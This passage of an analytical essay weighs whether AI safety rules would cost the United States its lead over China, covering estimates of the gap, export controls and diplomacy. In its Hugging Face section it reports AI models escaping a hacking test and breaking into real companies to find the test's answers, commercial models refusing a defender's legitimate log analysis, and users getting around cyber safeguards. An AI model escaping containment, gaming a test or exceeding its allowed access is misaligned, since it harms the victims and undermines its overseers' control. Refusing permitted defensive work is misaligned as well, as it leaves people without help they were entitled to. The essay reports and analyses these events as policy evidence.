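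Jaffer's objection to nuclear comparisons has also lost support among people who share his concern with national security. *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025) discusses a strategy paper that Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, wrote with Scale AI's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, and the former head of Google, Eric Schmidt, whom Jaffer quotes approvingly on immigration. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Defense, Tech Leaders Warn AI Could Unleash A New Cold War*, the three propose a doctrine of "mutual assured AI malfunction," in which a country would hold back from a reckless bid for AI dominance because it expected rivals to sabotage the project.

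The comparison is imperfect. Anyone can copy an open-weight model, so inspectors would find copies harder to count than warheads, and millions of people have good uses for these models. But Hendrycks and his co-authors are comparing the rivalry between states, and their argument doesn't require AI to be as destructive as a bomb. CNAS (2025), a commentary from another security think tank, criticized the framing of optimists against doomers as too simple and recommended humility.

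Uncertainty about the probability of extinction helps Jaffer's case less than it might seem to, because even a small probability could justify some regulation. If Hubinger's figure is a hundred times too high, the chance of extinction within a decade is 0.1%, which is an expected loss of 340,000 lives among the roughly 340 million people in the United States. A reporting rule that removed even one hundredth of that risk would save 3,400 lives on average, which would justify a substantial reporting burden. Nobody has shown that a reporting rule would reduce the risk that much, or that a pause would reduce it more.

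## Whether safety rules would cost the United States its lead

Jaffer's papers repeatedly raise the concern that a rule that made AI safer could still do more harm than good if it gave China the lead. He also recorded a podcast on the subject in the summer of 2026. The Center for the National Interest, which published the episode, writes in its introduction that Chinese open-weight models have closed much of the gap with American ones and are ahead by some measures. In its view, whoever leads decides who gets access to AI and what goes into the models. In China's case, that includes political censorship and, reportedly, deliberately weakened code for certain users. American companies adopt these models anyway, sometimes to save money and sometimes because American models won't do the work.

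This is the publisher's description, and Jaffer may have put it differently. The description also treats building the most capable model and getting the most people to use it as a single contest, though a country could win one and lose the other.

### How far ahead the United States is

Estimates from 2026 put the American lead at two to nine months. Most describe how long Chinese developers take to match the best American models. The lowest comes from Graylin, a technology executive with decades of experience in China, who wrote in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that the gap had narrowed from 12–14 months to two or three. The Cipher Brief, a national-security news site, reported that the Chinese company DeepSeek had acknowledged a gap of three to six months when it released its V4 model, while the research group Epoch AI put it at about seven. In June, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent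 described China as "trailing substantially," in a clip played on Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), but he gave no number. The writer Dan Wang's estimate, published in November in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, was six to nine months.

Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July, made the American lead look smaller. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) judged that it could compete with the latest models from leading American laboratories. Cain's *China has subverted the AI race* (2026) reported that independent evaluators ranked it third on a leading capability index, behind two American systems. But a rank doesn't show how far a model is behind the leader. Comparisons of released models also leave out unreleased ones, and OpenAI disclosed in July that it had an internal prototype more capable than its newest product. Six to nine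 months is a reasonable working estimate of the lead, since Wang's estimate is the most recent and agrees with Epoch's.

China is doing better at getting people to use its models. Graylin reports that in April 2026 four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter were Chinese, and that China's newest models cost about a tenth as much as comparable American ones. OpenRouter sells developers access to many companies' models, so its ranking leaves out everyone who uses ChatGPT or Claude directly. Even so, there is demand for Chinese models. Cursor, an American coding company, built its own model by adapting an earlier version of Kimi. Brookings' *Why Washington fears China’s open-source AI* (2026) attributes the appeal to customization and to low prices for about 90% of an American model's capabilities.

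Lighter regulation would do little to reduce that appeal. A company that wants a cheap model to run on its own machines can't get one from an American laboratory that only sells access, no matter how few safety rules the laboratory faces.

### What else explains the gap

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out that China has had the world's most burdensome AI rules for four years and largely caught up with the United States during that time. This suggests that strict regulation does not decide which country leads. According to Lawfare, every public-facing service in China must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China before launch, and more than 700 generative models had registered by the end of 2025.

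Carnegie adds that the rules didn't cause China's progress, and China might have advanced faster without them. Many of the rules also serve censorship, so they are a poor guide to how much an American safety test would burden developers. But China's progress under them refutes the strongest version of the race argument, that a country can't stay near the frontier if it requires review before release.

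Computing power probably matters more. Wang puts US capacity at roughly seven times China's, and Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts it at nine times. More chips let a laboratory run more experiments at once and, as AI takes over more of the research, more AI researchers.

American export controls on advanced chips are meant to preserve that advantage, but the evidence on whether they work is mixed. Graylin notes that the gap shrank while Washington was tightening the controls, and he argues that scarcity pushed Chinese companies to train models more efficiently and develop their own chips. But he also writes that the controls on chipmaking tools have limited China in the near term, and that its alternatives remain one or two generations behind. Another article in The Cipher Brief says the controls may have slowed the training of new Chinese models but finds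 no such effect on their deployment. The gap might have narrowed faster without the controls. Beijing also limits purchases by requiring Chinese companies to get approval before they buy Nvidia's H200 chips.

Copying is harder to measure. In distillation, a developer trains its model on the outputs of a better one. American companies want Washington to restrict the practice, and the Trump administration has denounced China for reverse engineering American models, according to CFR. Graylin doubts that copying explains most of China's progress, because researchers in China publish more than 40% of the world's AI papers and American laboratories use distillation too. Those facts show that China can innovate, but not how much any one Chinese model depends on copying. If Chinese models depend on it heavily, restricting access to American models would protect the lead better than avoiding safety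 rules.

Regulation can still reduce the American lead, and by how much depends on whether a rule delays a model's release or slows the research behind it. Cain reports that on August 4 the White House presented the largest laboratories with a voluntary framework that would give the government 30 days to test new models before their public release. If Congress made that mandatory, the lead in publicly released models, estimated at two to nine months, would shrink by one month. The loss wouldn't grow with each new model, because every model would face the same delay and the laboratories would keep training the next one in the meantime.

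A rule that slowed all American research by 10% would do more damage than a short test before release. The United States would lose 1.2 months a year to a rival that kept its pace, so a six-month lead would disappear in five years. Jaffer's warning fits a rule like that much better than it fits the test.

### The Hugging Face incident

The intrusion at Hugging Face gave both sides an example. The company disclosed it on July 16, 2026, and Jaffer discussed it on the podcast before OpenAI accepted responsibility.

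Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that an autonomous AI agent broke into part of the company's systems, leaving a log of more than 17,000 events. Staff tried to analyze the log with leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. The staff then installed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Opus and Fable were the models that had refused much of the work.

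So safeguards on American models did push a defender toward a Chinese one. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, responded, "We're only making ourselves less competitive," as quoted in Forlini's (2026) *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said that a company under attack can't use tools that refuse to examine malicious code. His business depends on open models, so he has a stake in that conclusion.

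Hugging Face is more cautious in its official statement, where it says the episode is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models." By running the model on its own machines, the company also avoided sending the stolen credentials in the log to an outside provider. That would have been a reason to choose an open-weight model even if Anthropic's model had completed the task, and an American open-weight model of similar ability would have worked just as well.

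A company can also fix this problem without dropping its safeguards. Diana Kelley, a security executive quoted in SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*, blamed the lack of a verified way for legitimate responders to bypass them. OpenAI had a program that gives vetted defenders wider access and added Hugging Face to it after the attack, but such a program helps only if defenders join before they need it.

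OpenAI (2026) later traced the incident to its own models, which had escaped a test of their hacking ability and broken into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. Although safeguards that were too blunt had hampered the defense, weaker safeguards and poor containment had made the attack possible.

Jaffer could fairly say that the case shows how a clumsy restriction drives users to Chinese models, and that the companies responded within weeks without an act of Congress. But no statute had required Anthropic's models to refuse, so the case isn't direct evidence about whether regulation does harm. The Trump administration had, however, pressed for tighter safeguards. In June it used export controls to block distribution of two Anthropic models after reports that users could get around Fable's cyber safeguards, and it asked OpenAI to restrict a model until the company could vouch for its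 safeguards. That pressure may have made Fable more likely to refuse, but the link is unproven.

The attack itself gives AI-safety advocates a stronger argument. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own tests and found three in which Claude had broken into a real company. Cain reports that two of the three victims hadn't noticed. A duty to contain and monitor such tests would apply only inside the laboratory, so it wouldn't make a model refuse a defender's request. Poor containment can also slow research. After the attack, OpenAI imposed strict controls "at the cost of research velocity" and withdrew its prototype from research.

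### Whether a short lead is worth protecting

Some critics deny that deregulation could secure the lead at all. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025), a law professor at Peking University, argues against what he calls the Regulation Sacrifice, the belief that moving a month faster does more for national security than any reduction in risk from oversight. He argues that AI capabilities spread too quickly for speed to give a lasting advantage, and cites a performance gap between American and Chinese systems that fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. He also argues that clear rules can help innovation by reducing uncertainty, and that racing spreads dangerous capabilities to everyone.

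The first of these arguments is the best, because a country that gives up a useful safeguard gains only a brief advantage if rivals catch up within months. The argument about innovation is weaker. Much of the research behind it concerns environmental rules, and a review Abiri cites found that their effects on competitiveness were generally small. This suggests that rules do little harm to competitiveness, but it doesn't show that they speed up innovation. Jaffer also doesn't hold the extreme belief that Abiri attacks, since he would accept regulation after a demonstrable market failure.

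Rapid spread also weakens safety rules. If a Chinese laboratory can publish a dangerous model several months after an American one declines to, the American rule has only delayed the model's release by those months. Sunstein (2026), in *AI Regulation and the China Question*, replies that a country can gain from regulating alone, as Americans benefit from their own clean-air law whether or not China has one. The comparison works well for a rule that stops an American model from damaging American hospitals, but less well for loss of control, because a Chinese system that escaped its developers could harm Americans too.

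Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China’s AI Is the New Missile Gap*, argues that people who expect China to win if America slows down overestimate Beijing's capabilities. The title refers to the late 1950s, when Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union had pulled ahead in long-range missiles. The computing figures support Vagle, but Kimi K3's ranking is a reason for caution about this view.

Jaffer's best answer is that even a short lead could matter a great deal. *The AI danger that matters most?* (Thiessen, 2026) quotes Chris Brose, president of the defense company Anduril, who fears that a country might never recover a lost lead. Better AI helps build better AI, so the leader could keep widening the gap. A lead of a few months could also matter in cybersecurity, where the country that gets a powerful model first can find and fix its own weaknesses before an enemy has the same tool.

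But the belief that AI will soon improve itself is also a reason for safety rules, because a system that improves too fast for rivals to keep up may also improve too fast for its developers to check. For ordinary military uses, a lead of months matters less than it sounds. The Cipher Brief argues that armed forces take years to integrate AI. Graylin cites reports that American planners used a 20-month-old model in recent operations against Iran, partly because certification was slow.

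Chinese military researchers fear that American AI could help the United States find and strike China's nuclear missiles, according to a New York Times review of more than 100 Chinese studies described in *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026). Their fear supports Jaffer's view that the American lead has strategic value. It also suggests that pressing the advantage could be dangerous, because a government that expects to lose its deterrent may act rashly in a crisis.

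Jaffer could add that China may not slow down if America does. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) accuses Beijing of taking the benefits of trade agreements while using its power to avoid enforcement. Graylin, who is more hopeful, compares the situation to a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters do best by working together, but one who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. Because the two countries deal with each other repeatedly, he recommends that each start by cooperating and then respond in kind. That strategy requires each side to see what the other has done, and although satellites can spot a large data center, they can't show which model is being trained there.

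### Fearing both China and unsafe AI

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, shares Jaffer's fear of a Chinese lead but still wants to slow down. He supports controls on chip sales to China, which would give the United States more room to do so. According to *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI* (Carr, 2026), his proposal starts with independent evaluators inside AI companies, then moves to regulation and coordination among democracies. It ends with global agreements that include China and cover testing, dangerous uses and the pace of development.

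Jaffer also accepts some limits on technology exports, so he and Amodei disagree mainly about how the United States should use its lead. Jaffer wants to extend it, while Amodei would give up some of it to make AI safer. Like Jaffer, Amodei has a commercial interest, since chip controls hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

Parrack thinks the United States could adopt Amodei's approach and keep its lead because its advantage in computing power would last through a pause in research. He considers the objection that China might pool its chips while American companies compete with one another. At his nine-to-one ratio of American to Chinese computing power, four American laboratories with equal shares would each still have more than twice as much as all of China. The argument is weaker if export controls fail, a possibility Parrack also considers.

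Amodei has tried a small version of this himself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he announced on November 30 that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. If they are right, the delay has almost no effect on the United States' position in the race, but it also adds little time for safety research.

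Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that America can't simply stop while China continues, but says Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks how a marginal advantage in models would become military domination, and why the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to make industry, energy and alliances irrelevant. Both questions also apply to Jaffer's argument.

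### Beijing's response and the talks

Some Chinese experts say that American supporters and opponents of an AI slowdown both want to contain China, according to *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026), a summary by the Russian state outlet Sputnik of a report in China's Global Times. Beijing may therefore see an offer to slow down together as a trap, especially if it comes with chip controls.

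Yet China's government has its own reasons to want AI under control. Hengesbaugh writes in *Why runaway AI development does not serve China's interests* that in September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called for "healthy and orderly" development and a "comprehensive security barrier." In July, Ruwitch (2026) reported in *Who should regulate global AI?* that China had also made a bid to lead global AI regulation. Neither proves that Beijing would accept limits on its most advanced models, and a government can promote global rules because it expects to write them.

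After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington in September, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. The two met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterward that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said that AI should stay "always under human control," Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Bessent said the two presidents had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks.
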